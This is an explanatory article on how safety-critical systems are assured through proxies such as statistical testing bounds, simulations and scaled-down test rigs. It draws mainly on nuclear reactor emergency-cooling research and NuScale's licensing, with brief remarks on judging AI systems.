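# Simulations, digital twins and scaled-down rigs in safety assurance, and what they can show about critical AI systems

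## Why critical systems are judged through proxies

A safety-critical system, such as a nuclear reactor, an airliner or a car, is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Before such a system goes into service, somebody has to decide it is safe enough. Much of the evidence for that decision comes from proxies, which are things people test or compute in place of the real system in real use. Engineers test a small copy, run a computer model, or fit a formula to earlier measurements. Developers and regulators now judge AI systems largely by proxy too, including both systems that control part of a power grid and language-model agents, which are programs in which a text-generating model plans and carries out tasks.

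Critical systems are judged through proxies when testing the real system is impractical. Some accidents are too dangerous to stage. Nobody would break the main cooling pipe of a working reactor to find out whether the emergency pumps can cope. Sometimes the real system does not exist yet, because the regulator has to rule on a design before anyone builds it. Other accidents are too rare to wait for. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) put the fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who took one flight a day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

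Many components can be tested directly. A manufacturer can fire a curtain airbag in a laboratory as many times as it needs, at different temperatures and impact angles, because an airbag does one simple thing in conditions that engineers can recreate. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, contrasts the airbag with the driverless car, which has to deal with whatever turns up on the road.

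### How long a clean test has to run

Suppose a system fails with probability p in any given hour, independently of the other hours. The chance that it runs for one hour without failing is 1 − p, and for n hours in a row it is (1 − p)ⁿ.

Now suppose a tester has watched n hours go by without a failure and wants to claim that the true rate is below p. If the true rate were p or worse, a clean run that long would happen by luck with probability (1 − p)ⁿ at most. To make the claim with 95% confidence, the tester needs that probability to be 5% or less:

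(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and therefore n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, so n is about 3/p. The calculation is the same whether n is measured in hours, miles or emergency calls on a shutdown system.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the most frequently quoted requirement for civil airliners as fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours of operation without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would still need 340 years. The requirement is reasonable, because by the paper's figures it leaves roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft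 over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

Cars crash far more often than airliners, but measuring their safety on the road still takes a long time. American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, the rate that Kalra and Paddock used. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death, which is three divided by that rate. A fleet of 100 cars, running around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover the distance. A fleet of 10,000 would need six weeks, as Kalra noted in RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), but the test would put 10,000 cars of unknown safety on public roads.

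Testing requires the fewest miles when the cars have a perfect record. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take more than 11 billion. Minor harm is much easier to measure. Reported crashes of any kind occur at a rate of 190 per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars crash no more often than that. Road testing can therefore establish a car's crash rate long before its death rate.

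Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, counted 170.7 million miles without a human driver through December 2025. Even more than 275 million miles would satisfy the formula only if there had been no deaths and the car, software and driving conditions had stayed the same throughout. Lorenzo Strigini states the second condition in a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He thinks the RAND conclusion is right for anyone whose only evidence is accident-free driving. Strictly, though, the count restarts with each new software release or new city, unless somebody can argue that the old miles still apply.

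### Why software makes it worse

The bound applies to any system, but the first people alarmed by it worked on software. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a program that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. Running one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years on average, and running ten copies at once would reduce this to 114,000 years. Most of the paper examines ways engineers hoped to avoid this wait.

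One hope was to fix bugs during testing and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which the failure probability of one program fell from 0.98 per input after one fix to 0.0008 after six. If the trend held, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years. Each bug takes longer to find than the last because the ones that remain rarely cause failures.

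Running tests faster than real time helps with slow systems. A program that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to process it could complete the required testing in 1.3 years. But a flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs every second, so there is no idle time between inputs to skip. The tester also has to work out whether each answer was correct.

The most attractive idea, borrowed from hardware, was to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli discuss, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The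 different teams' programs had trouble with the same inputs. For more reliable programs, a test without joint failures doesn't show that the versions fail independently. If they fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will most likely reveal no joint failures, and the engineers may credit the system with a reliability hundreds of times better than it has.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which treat probability as a degree of belief that is revised with evidence. If an observer starts out knowing nothing about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a one-in-a-thousand chance of lasting another million. To believe that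 a program will more likely than not run for a billion hours without failure, the observer must first watch it do so for a billion hours, or have more or less believed it from the start.

In physical engineering, there can be strong grounds for trusting a system before it enters service. A bridge that holds under twice its expected load will very probably hold under the expected load, because steel responds smoothly to force. Software lacks this smoothness. It fails on particular combinations of inputs, and testers often have no equivalent of load to increase. A good record on earlier projects also adds little confidence. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, the formula that Littlewood and Strigini use gives a probability of 11/12 that it succeeds next time, far below what an airliner needs. Mathematical proofs cover a formal description of the program and its surroundings,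 and that description may be wrong.

The 1993 arguments apply when the target lies far beyond any feasible test, and they don't rule out measuring software reliability at less demanding levels. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that this is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in all of them. Regulators have responded to the harder targets in two ways. In aviation, they declined to set a reliability figure for software and asked for good practice and documentation instead. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, a senior official at the British Civil Aviation Authority, conceding that his agency could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified. British nuclear regulators were more honest. In their guidelines, they told designers never to assume that safety software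 fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and to get the rest of the safety from separate equipment. By the 3/p rule, supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, which a laboratory can run if the emergencies are simulated.

Machine learning has much further to go to reach the reliability required of critical systems. The National Academies compare a 5% error rate, which is excellent on a well-known image-recognition test, with the failure rates below one in a billion that safety standards require of critical subsystems. The comparison is loose, because a misread image does not necessarily cause an accident and a car sees the same pedestrian in many frames. But the gap is seven orders of magnitude, so even a loose comparison shows a large shortfall.

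### The kinds of proxy

A test rig is a physical apparatus, often scaled down, that reproduces part of a system's behaviour. Shipbuilders, for example, tow a model hull a few metres long through a tank to learn how much power the full-sized ship will need. The results are reliable to the extent that the small system behaves like the large one, a property engineers call similarity. Errors come from scaling distortion, the differences that arise because no model can match the original in every respect at once.

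A simulation is a computed imitation of a system and its surroundings, run forward in time. For example, a program can calculate, millisecond by millisecond, how a car crumples against a wall. A single crash may take a whole night to compute, so engineers often fit a fast formula or a neural network to a few hundred results and use that to estimate the effect of a change, such as a stiffer seat belt, in an instant. The formula or network is called a surrogate model. It is a proxy for the simulation, which is itself a proxy for the real crash. Surrogate models can also stand in for experiments or other slow calculations.

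A digital twin is a simulation of one particular physical system, kept up to date with data from that system. An airline might keep one for each of its jet engines and correct it after every flight using that engine's temperature and vibration readings. People also apply the term to ordinary simulations that receive no data from a physical system.

Engineers can also connect real hardware to a simulation. For example, they can put a real brake controller on a bench and have a computer simulate the car and the road. The computer sends the controller the wheel-speed signals of a skidding car and reacts to its commands.

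### What it takes to trust one

An invented example helps explain the terms. Engineers write a program that calculates how far a car travels after the driver brakes. For a car moving at 20 metres per second on dry asphalt, with a friction coefficient of 0.7, the program gives a distance of 29 metres.

Verification means checking that a model or program has been built and solved correctly. Here the engineers can compare the output with the textbook formula, speed squared divided by twice the coefficient of friction times gravity, which also gives 29 metres. If the program had confused kilometres per hour with metres per second, the two results would clearly differ.

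Validation means checking the model against measurements of the real thing, for a stated use. The engineers test a car on a track and find that it needs 33 metres to stop, four more than the program predicted. The program solves its equations correctly, but the equations leave out the fraction of a second that real brakes take to engage. The use has to be stated because a four-metre error hardly matters in a classroom but matters a great deal to someone setting the gap between automated lorries.

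Uncertainty quantification means stating how far off a prediction may be and what could cause the error. If the friction could be anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8, the calculated distance ranges from 25 to 34 metres before anyone corrects for the slow brakes.

The validation domain is the range of conditions in which someone has compared the model with measurements, which here might be speeds of 10 to 30 metres per second on dry and wet asphalt. For ice, the program returns 204 metres with no warning that ice is outside this domain. The track tests did not measure the model's predictive capability, which is how well it predicts what happens outside the validation domain. Credibility is the documented grounds for trusting a model for a particular decision, so the same program can be credible for one decision but not another. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024)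 likewise require models to be valid for the task at hand.

They also use "validation" in a sense common in systems engineering, to mean checking that the written safety requirements address all the hazards. They attribute the failures behind modern aircraft accidents to requirements that missed or misjudged a hazard, and none of the accidents to failed verification. An engineer can build the same oversight into a simulator, and tests run in it will then fail to reveal the problem.

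A simulator can run the three billion hours that the 3/p bound requires, if somebody pays for the computers. But those hours count as evidence about real flight only as far as the simulation resembles it. Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to account for this, which is to estimate the probability that an assumption holds and treat the system as failing whenever it does not. By this method, an engineer who sees one chance in a thousand that the simulator leaves out something fatal cannot claim a failure probability below one in a thousand, however many hours the simulator runs without a failure.

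Anyone who offers a proxy as evidence of safety has to explain what it stood for, how they showed that it was like the real system, and what it left out. The braking program stood for a car stopping on a straight, level road. Track tests on dry and wet asphalt showed that it matched a real car to within four metres. It left out the delay in the brakes, ice, bends, worn tyres and drivers who look up too late.

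## Emergency reactor cooling: small rigs checked at full size

Much of what engineers know about how a reactor behaves when a cooling pipe breaks comes from small test rigs. A full-size rig for part of that accident came after many of the small ones, so its results show where the small rigs were right and where they were misleading.

### A broken cooling pipe

A pressurised water reactor keeps its cooling water at around 150 times atmospheric pressure so that it doesn't boil. Pumps send the water into the reactor vessel through pipes called cold legs. The water runs down the downcomer, a ring-shaped gap just inside the vessel wall, then turns at the bottom and rises through the core, where it absorbs heat from the fuel rods. It leaves through the hot legs and passes through steam generators on its way back to the pumps.

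In a loss-of-coolant accident, water escapes from this circuit faster than the plant's normal supply can replace it. *Reactor Safety Issues Resolved by the 2D/3D Program* (Damerell and Simons, 1993) describes what happens when a cold leg breaks wide open. Much of the water flashes into steam and drives the rest out through the break. After about 25 seconds, the pressure in the vessel has fallen to that of the containment building around it, about 3.5 bar (one bar is roughly atmospheric pressure). The chain reaction has stopped by then, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, and hardly any steam flows past to carry the heat away. Meanwhile, tanks of pressurised water have begun to empty into the cold legs, which they do automatically once the vessel pressure drops below their own (14 to 46 bar, depending on the plant).

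This emergency water has to run down the downcomer and fill the bottom of the vessel before it can rise into the core. But steam rushing up the downcomer towards the break can sweep the water around the top and out through the broken pipe before any of it reaches the fuel. Engineers call this bypass, and the fuel keeps getting hotter while it lasts.

No operator can stage such an accident in a power plant, because the test might destroy the core and release radioactive material. Bhowmik, Sabharwall and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling methodologies and similarity analysis for thermal hydraulics test facility development*, say full-scale nuclear tests are neither feasible nor safe. A full-size copy without nuclear fuel avoids the radiation but needs a huge building, water supply and power supply, often while the reactor design is still changing. Nearly all rigs are therefore small and use electric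 heaters in place of fuel. The notable exception is the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) in Idaho, a small reactor with a nuclear core that engineers used for accident experiments.

### Making a small rig behave like a reactor

For a rig to be similar to a reactor, certain dimensionless ratios must have the same values in both. Engineers derive these ratios from the laws of conservation of mass, momentum and energy.

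A simplified case shows how this works. Suppose a volume V of water gains heat from the fuel at a rate Q and also takes up heat from hot metal walls of area A. If the water doesn't boil, conservation of energy gives

ρVc · dT/dt = Q + hA(T_w − T)

Here ρ is the density of the water, c is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of it by one degree, T is its temperature and T_w is the wall temperature. The coefficient h describes how readily heat passes from the metal into the water.

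The next step is to replace seconds and degrees with units taken from the accident itself. Time becomes a fraction of t₀, the length of the phase under study, and temperature becomes a multiple of ΔT, a typical temperature rise. With τ = t/t₀ and θ = T/ΔT, the equation becomes

dθ/dτ = Qt₀/(ρVcΔT) + [hAt₀/(ρVc)] · (θ_w − θ)

Only two ratios then govern the behaviour. Qt₀/(ρVcΔT) compares the heat coming from the fuel with the heat needed to warm the water by ΔT. hAt₀/(ρVc) measures how strongly the walls affect the water. If the rig and the reactor have the same two ratios, starting temperature and wall temperature, their water follows the same temperature curve, whatever the difference in size. The method requires equations that hold for both the rig and the reactor. Engineers have such equations for water and steam, but so far not for the behaviour of a language model.

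A real analysis includes boiling, friction, gravity and the flow of steam past water, so it produces far more ratios. D'Auria, Lanfredini and Muellner, in *Scaling Analysis in BEPU Licensing of LWR*, mention a study of three rigs for one reactor design that identified about 30. They consider it impossible to match them all at once, and two familiar ratios from fluid mechanics show why. The Froude number compares a flow's inertia with gravity and depends on v²/L, where v is speed and L is size. The Reynolds number compares inertia with viscosity and depends on vL. A quarter-size rig filled with the same water would have to run at half the reactor's flow speed to match the Froude number, but at four times the reactor's flow speed to match the Reynolds number.

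Designers therefore match the ratios that dominate and accept scaling distortion in the others. To decide which ones dominate, experts draw up a phenomena identification and ranking table. They list the processes at work in a particular accident and rank each by its effect on a chosen safety measure, usually the peak temperature of the fuel's metal cladding. They also rate how well each process is understood, and any that matters a great deal but is poorly understood needs an experiment. The ranking has to allow for the phases of the accident, since bypass matters while the vessel is refilling but hardly at all once water covers the core. The ranking also depends on judgement, and it will omit any process that nobody has thought of.

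The most common way to build a rig for the whole cooling system is power-to-volume scaling, which follows from the simplified equation. If the rig uses water at the reactor's temperature and pressure, ρ, c and ΔT match the reactor's. Reducing the heating power and the volume by the same factor keeps Q/V the same, so events take as long in the rig as in the plant. Designers also keep the rig at full height, because the weight of tall columns of water drives much of the flow.

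A rig with the reactor's full height and 1/48 of its volume must also have 1/48 of its cross-section, so its pipes are narrower by a factor of about 6.9, the square root of 48. A pipe 750 millimetres across, the size of a full-scale hot leg, becomes 108 millimetres across in the rig. The wall area per cubic metre of water in a round pipe is four divided by the diameter in metres, or 5.3 square metres in the reactor and 37 in the rig. In the equation, the ratio for the fuel matches exactly, but the ratio for the walls is about seven times too large. While the metal stays hot, it heats each litre of water in the rig about seven times as fast as it would in the reactor.

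According to the *OECD/NEA/CSNI state-of-the-art report on scaling* (Mascari, D'Auria and colleagues, 2023), small rigs exaggerate the effect of heat stored in the metal, which is a problem when testing a fast accident such as a large pipe break. They also exaggerate the heat lost through the walls to the surroundings, which is a problem when testing a slow leak. Designers partly compensate with insulation, with electric heating coils around the pipes, or by changing the heating power over time. Narrow pipes also cause too much friction, so designers sometimes make them wider and shorter than the scale calls for. A tall, thin rig also leaves the water little room to behave differently on one side of the vessel than on the other, which is harder to fix.

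A shorter rig reduces some of these distortions and introduces others. *Scaling, Experiment, and Code Assessment on an Integral Testing Facility* (Yang, Choi and colleagues, 2011) describes PUMA, a rig at Purdue University that imitates a boiling water reactor at 1/4.5 of the height and about 1/580 of the volume. Water falls a shorter distance in PUMA, so events run faster by the square root of 4.5, and an hour in the plant takes about 28 minutes in the rig. By the same arithmetic as before, PUMA has about 11 times as much wall per litre of water as the plant, compared with 24 times for a full-height rig of that volume. But PUMA operates only at low pressure, so its tests begin after the pressure has dropped to 10 bar, and a computer simulation of the first part of the accident supplies the starting conditions.

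Some rigs reproduce only one phenomenon. Such a rig might contain just the downcomer, at or near full size, with boilers and pumps supplying the steam and water that would come from the rest of the reactor. It has less distortion than a rig for the whole cooling system, but the experimenters have to know what to feed into it. A whole-system rig shows how the core, pipes, pumps and steam generators affect one another, but it almost always has to be small. According to Mascari and colleagues, engineers can often apply results from a single-phenomenon rig to a reactor, with caution. They generally can't do this with results from a whole-system rig, so they check a simulation against those results and then use it to calculate what the reactor would do.

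### Emergency water in the small rigs

American researchers studied bypass during the 1970s at Battelle's laboratories in Columbus, Ohio, and at Creare, an engineering company in New Hampshire. They blew steam up a model downcomer, poured water in at the top and measured how much reached the bottom. Glaeser and Rohatgi (2019), in *Scaling Ability of the Counter-Current Flow Limitation (CCFL) Correlations*, list the rigs' sizes as 1/30, 1/15, 2/15 and 1/5 of a reactor's length. Even a 1/5 rig holds less than a hundredth of a reactor's water if all its dimensions shrink equally.

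Results from the small rigs agreed with one another quite well. In *Progress on ECC Bypass Scaling*, Rothe, Crowley and Block (1978) reported that they could unify nearly all the existing data from model vessels, but wrote that methods of extrapolating to full size "remain equivocal".

The two main candidate formulas both compare the upward push of the steam with the weight of the water. In the Wallis formula, the steam speed needed to hold the water back grows with the square root of the channel's size. In the Kutateladze formula, channel size doesn't matter, because surface tension limits how large the waves on a film of water can grow before the steam tears them apart. The critical wavelength is about 2.4 millimetres at 4 bar in any vessel. For a reactor five times the size of the rig, the Wallis formula predicts that steam must move √5, or about 2.2, times as fast to stop the water, while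 the Kutateladze formula predicts the same speed as in the rig. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recommended the Kutateladze formula for full-size reactors, which was the more cautious choice because it predicts more bypass.

### The full-size rig at Mannheim

Germany, Japan and the United States settled the question through the 2D/3D programme, a joint research effort named after the two- and three-dimensional flows it studied. It lasted about 15 years and cost around $500 million. Damerell and Simons record that its founders considered one full-size rig for the whole accident but found it too expensive and technically impractical, so they divided the work. Japan built two rigs with electrically heated cores at roughly 1/20 scale. Germany built the Upper Plenum Test Facility (UPTF) in Mannheim, which had a full-size vessel and pipes, with nozzles injecting steam and water in place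 of a heated core. The United States supplied advanced instruments and a simulation program called TRAC to connect the results.

In the full-size downcomer, how much cold water reached the bottom depended on which cold leg it came from. Glaeser and Rohatgi describe a test in which 320 kilograms of steam flowed upwards each second while cold water entered through three unbroken legs. Most of the water from the leg beside the break went straight out through the break, while the water from the two legs on the far side fell to the bottom almost undisturbed. The steam had room to flow around the falling water on its way to the break, but both formulas were based on steam and water being evenly mixed all the way round the downcomer.

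In 1990, Beckjord, then the NRC's director of research, reported the results to the agency's reactor regulation office in *Emergency Core Coolant Bypass in a PWR*. Under the conditions of one series of UPTF tests, the Kutateladze formula fitted to Creare's 1/5-scale data predicted that no water would reach the bottom of the vessel. The Wallis formula predicted about a tenth of what the experimenters measured.

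Tests that followed the accident through time gave a similar result. In UPTF, water began to reach the bottom of the vessel while the pressure was still 8 to 11 bar, and soon arrived at about 90% of the rate at which the pumps supplied it. The bottom was full after about 16 seconds, only five seconds after the pressure had finished falling. In one of the Japanese rigs, the Cylindrical Core Test Facility (CCTF), refilling didn't begin until the vessel had lost practically all its pressure, and the experimenters saw no noticeable difference between the cold legs. CCTF had 1/21 of a reactor's volume at full height, so it was only about 1/4.6 as wide.

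LOFT is an exception. At 1/50 scale, it was smaller than CCTF, but Beckjord found that its results tended to support those from UPTF. He doesn't explain why. An engineer who trusted CCTF over LOFT because it was larger would have chosen the wrong rig.

Glaeser and Rohatgi explain the change by describing three flow patterns. In the narrowest gaps, water forms bridges and globules that the steam can easily push upwards. In wider gaps, it runs down the walls as a film, and the steam raises waves on it. In a gap as large as a reactor's, water falls in sheets under the cold legs far from the break while steam escapes elsewhere, so the two hardly interact. They conclude that nobody can extrapolate to a reactor from a downcomer whose circumference is less than a ninth of full size, which rules out the 1/30 and 1/15 rigs. A larger rig was not always enough, because the two formulas that failed in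 UPTF had been fitted at 1/5 scale.

Glaeser then devised a formula that accounts for each cold leg's distance from the break, using a length proportional to sin²(φ/2), where φ is the angle around the vessel between the leg and the break. In UPTF this length is about six times as large for a leg 135 degrees from the break as for one 45 degrees away. The formula fits the UPTF data well, but this is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because Glaeser derived the formula from those data and no other full-size rig has measured bypass.

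### Which way the small rigs had erred

The small rigs erred on the safe side about bypass, making emergency cooling look worse than it is. American licensing rules went further, requiring reactor owners to assume that all the water injected during the bypass period was lost. Damerell and Simons report that the vessel starts refilling while the pressure is still falling, so water reaches the core about 10 seconds earlier than the old assumption allowed, and the fuel is about 100 degrees cooler when the water arrives. The 100-degree figure is calculated, because UPTF had no fuel rods to heat up.

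In the next phase of the accident, by contrast, tests in small rigs showed too little water being lost. Once the bottom of the vessel is full, the weight of the water in the downcomer pushes water up into the core. Steam crossing the top of the downcomer carries some of its water out through the break, and boiling against the hot walls lowers the level further. In full-height rigs with a scaled-down downcomer, the steam moves more slowly than in a reactor and carries away less water. Safety analyses had usually assumed a full downcomer. Damerell and Simons estimate that the level can drop by up to a metre, which would make the fuel about 15 degrees hotter.

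That error is small compared with the 100 degrees gained from faster refilling, but the two errors had opposite signs even though they came from the same part of the reactor in the same accident. An engineer who had learned from the bypass tests that small rigs are pessimistic would have been wrong about the downcomer a few seconds later in that accident.

The small-rig results for water flowing through a horizontal pipe held at full size. In some smaller leaks, steam leaves the core through the hot legs while condensed water runs back underneath it. The Wallis formula describes this flow at every size tested, including UPTF's 750-millimetre hot leg. The formula holds because gravity pulls the waves in a horizontal pipe back down across the direction of flow, and the size of the waves depends on the pipe's diameter in small and large pipes alike.

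The UPTF data also led to a better simulation. In one test, 47% of the injected water reached the bottom of the vessel. An earlier version of TRAC calculated 24%, and the next version calculated about 47%. The newer version reproduced the uneven flow only when users divided the downcomer into eight sectors around the vessel instead of four. The calculations came after the tests, so they show that the program can describe the flow once somebody knows to look for it. The newer version still seriously underestimated the water delivered in another UPTF test, where water entered the downcomer directly.

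UPTF had distortions of its own. Beckjord estimated that the downcomer wall of a real reactor gives off three to five times as much heat as UPTF's, which would cause slightly more bypass at first. But large American plants inject 700 to 970 kilograms of water a second through each cold leg, compared with 500 in UPTF, and more cold water condenses more steam. He expected the two differences roughly to cancel and used TRAC to account for what remained. Damerell and Simons add that some reactors have a cylindrical shield inside the downcomer that blocks about 30% of the flow area. UPTF had no such shield, and they weren't sure whether one would help the water down or hold it back.

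### How much distortion is too much

The international review that Mascari and colleagues summarise, published in 2016 by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, concludes from the bypass tests that scaling works only while the underlying physics stays the same. A larger vessel may have a different flow pattern, which extrapolation from small rigs cannot predict. Matching the ratios in a set of equations doesn't help if the equations describe an evenly mixed flow and the real flow splits in two. The review also mentions the engineer Salomon Levy's observation that size has little effect once a rig is at least a third as large as the reactor, but few whole-system rigs are close to that size.

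Engineers haven't agreed on how much distortion they can tolerate even when the physics stays the same. They can compare each ratio in the rig with its value in the reactor, but they have no method for converting the difference into an error in fuel temperature. The walls of the 1/48 rig have seven times too much influence, but engineers can't tell from that figure alone whether the hottest fuel rod would be 5 or 200 degrees off. The review also counts errors in simulations as distortions, and a large error can have a small effect on temperature. The earlier version of TRAC predicted that only half the right amount of water would be delivered in the UPTF test, but according to Damerell and Simons this raised its estimate of the highest fuel temperature by no more than 19 degrees. Distortions can also build up over the course of an accident. Mascari and colleagues accept larger distortions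 in a test meant to check a simulation than in one meant to measure how far off the simulation is.

D'Auria and colleagues describe a wider "scaling controversy", in which engineers distrust small-scale results whenever the stakes are high. Their example is the first atomic bomb, which its makers tested at full size. Some specialists think better scaling analysis, combined with experiments, could greatly reduce the need for computer simulation. But D'Auria and colleagues think simulations are indispensable, because distorted results can't be scaled up directly.

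One way to test whether a simulation stays accurate as scale changes is to run the same accident in rigs of different sizes and compare the simulation's errors. D'Auria and colleagues report that in such tests the errors did not depend on size. This is good evidence for the range of sizes tested but weaker evidence for a reactor many times larger, since Rothe and colleagues had also fitted nearly all the small-rig data on bypass before anyone had a full-size vessel to test.

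## NuScale: licensing a reactor before one was built

At the end of 2016, the American company NuScale Power asked the NRC to certify its design for a small reactor. The agency certified the design in January 2023, before anyone had built the reactor. The evidence came from test rigs, trials of single components and, above all, simulations.

The NRC's *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023), the rule that approved the design, describes a plant with up to 12 modules standing in a shared pool of water. Each module is a complete reactor producing 50 megawatts of electricity. Its core and two steam generators sit inside one vessel, closely surrounded by a steel containment vessel. The cooling water circulates without pumps or electric power. The core heats the water, which rises up the middle of the vessel, transfers its heat to the steam generators and sinks back down around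 the sides. In an accident, valves at the top release steam into the containment vessel, where it condenses, and the water returns to the core through other valves, again without electric power.

*Overview of NuScale Testing Programs*, by NuScale's engineers Houser, Young and Rasmussen, describes data from existing whole-system rigs as of limited use for such an unusual design, so the company developed its own rig. NuScale used the rig's results to check a simulation program, as had been done with the older rigs. It then used the program to calculate what a full-size module would do, and the NRC judged those calculated results.

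### From rig to licence

The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.203 sets out the procedure for getting from one to the other. The NRC announced the guide in *Regulatory Guide* (2006), a notice that describes it as guidance for companies that develop and assess evaluation models. An evaluation model is everything used to calculate how an accident would unfold, including the simulation program, its input and the assumptions made.

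The work has four stages: requirements, assessment data, the model itself and a decision on whether it is adequate. Developers first name the accident, the plant and the quantity that matters most, such as the temperature of the fuel cladding. They then rank the phenomena in a table by importance. Where existing measurements of the most important ones are inadequate, they run experiments on rigs that reproduce a single phenomenon or the whole system.

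The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Incorporation of advanced accident analysis methodology into safety analysis reports* (2003) explains that the programs used to model reactor accidents solve six equations, for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy in the water and in the steam. Formulas fitted to experiments supply the rest, such as the friction between steam and water. The programs therefore already include results from small rigs before anyone checks them against a rig.

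In the last stage, developers compare the program's predictions with the measurements and decide whether the program is good enough for the accident they named. If it isn't, they have to improve the model or get more data.

The NRC has companion instructions for its reviewers. A version written for another small reactor, *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods*, tells them to insist on a frozen program, meaning that the version checked against experiments must be the version submitted for approval, because even small changes can alter seemingly unrelated results. Developers must also use the same program settings for the rig as for the plant, so they can't tune the program to each experiment.

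Reviewers also want every important measurement compared with the program's predictions, because two errors can cancel. A program might overestimate both how much water is lost and how well the fuel is cooled, and so predict the right temperature in the rig. The two errors may grow by different amounts in a reactor, and the prediction could then be badly wrong.

### Adding up the uncertainty

From 1974, American rules required reactor owners to calculate the effects of a large pipe break using pessimistic assumptions, including the loss of all the emergency water injected during bypass. *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins* (Boyack, Duffey and colleagues, 1988) describes an earlier calculation in which removing five of these assumptions lowered the fuel's peak temperature late in the accident by about 390 degrees. The old method almost certainly erred on the safe side, but it didn't show by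 how much.

In 1988, the NRC began allowing owners to calculate the accident realistically instead, provided they also worked out how far off the calculation might be and still stayed within the limits after allowing for that error. The best-known limit is 1,204 °C for the hottest cladding. To show that such an analysis was feasible, the NRC and its contractors developed a method called Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty, or CSAU (nuclear engineers call a simulation program a "code").

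CSAU has 14 steps. In the early ones, which resemble the first stages of Regulatory Guide 1.203, engineers specify the accident and the plant, rank the phenomena by importance, freeze the program, and check that it can represent the important phenomena. They then compare the program with experiments to estimate the range of error in each important quantity and to see whether the error changes with the size of the rig. Finally, they feed those ranges into a simulation of the full-size plant and combine the effects on fuel temperature.

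Boyack and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated cold-leg break in a Westinghouse reactor, using TRAC, which the 2D/3D programme also used. For the temperature peak just after the break, they picked seven uncertain inputs, including how easily heat crosses the gap between fuel and cladding and how fast water escapes through the break. They gave each input a range and treated every value in it as equally likely, because they found no evidence for any other distribution.

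Combining seven ranges properly takes thousands of calculations, far too many for TRAC. The team therefore calculated the peak temperature for 184 combinations of inputs, then fitted response surfaces, a type of surrogate model, to the results. They used these surfaces to estimate the peak temperature for 50,000 random combinations. In 95% of cases, the estimate was no higher than 786 °C.

The 50,000 samples made the estimate from the formula more precise, but they added no information about the reactor beyond what the 184 runs had provided.

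The team left some known errors out of the sampling because TRAC lacked the physics, contained a mistake or would have cost too much to run. It estimated these errors separately and adjusted the result for them. For the last temperature peak of the accident, sampling gave a 95% value of 724 °C. Allowing for a heat-transfer formula that was wrongly implemented added 89 degrees. Allowing for steam binding, in which water carried out of the core turns to steam and slows the refilling, added another 59. Correcting TRAC's underestimate of the emergency water in the Mannheim tests subtracted 19. With two smaller corrections, the total came to 856 °C.

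That was still about 350 degrees below the limit, but the corrections had moved the highest temperature from the start of the accident to its later phase. The sampling could not have revealed this because every sample depended on the same faulty program. The team found these errors by studying the program and comparing it with experiments.

### Why 59 runs can be enough

Computers are now fast enough that engineers often skip the response surface and run the program itself with randomly drawn inputs, which takes surprisingly few runs.

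Let T be the temperature that the program would exceed in 5% of all possible cases. A single random run has a 95% chance of coming out no higher than T. For n independent runs, the chance that all of them do so is 0.95ⁿ:

0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.051

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

With 59 runs, the chance that all of them fall below T is less than 5%. Engineers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the hottest run is at least as hot as 95% of all cases. The 3/p rule for failure-free testing uses the same calculation and gives 60 runs when p is 0.05.

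The number of runs needed doesn't depend on how many inputs are uncertain, whereas a response surface usually needs more runs for each added input. Engineers also don't have to assume anything about how the resulting temperatures are distributed. But the answer is rough, since the hottest run may lie well above T and will differ from one batch to the next.

Engineers also have to fix the number of runs in advance. If the hottest of 59 runs comes out above the limit, and they run another 59 and report the cooler batch, the chance of understating T rises from just under 5% to more than 9%. They can instead plan from the start to report the second-hottest run, but then they need 93 runs for the same confidence.

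This arithmetic doesn't test whether the program is accurate. If the program calculates fuel temperatures that are 100 degrees too low, it does so in all 59 runs, and the arithmetic still gives 95% confidence. The same happens if someone chose too narrow a range for one of the inputs. The 95% confidence applies only to what the program would calculate, and only the comparison with experiments shows whether those results apply to a reactor.

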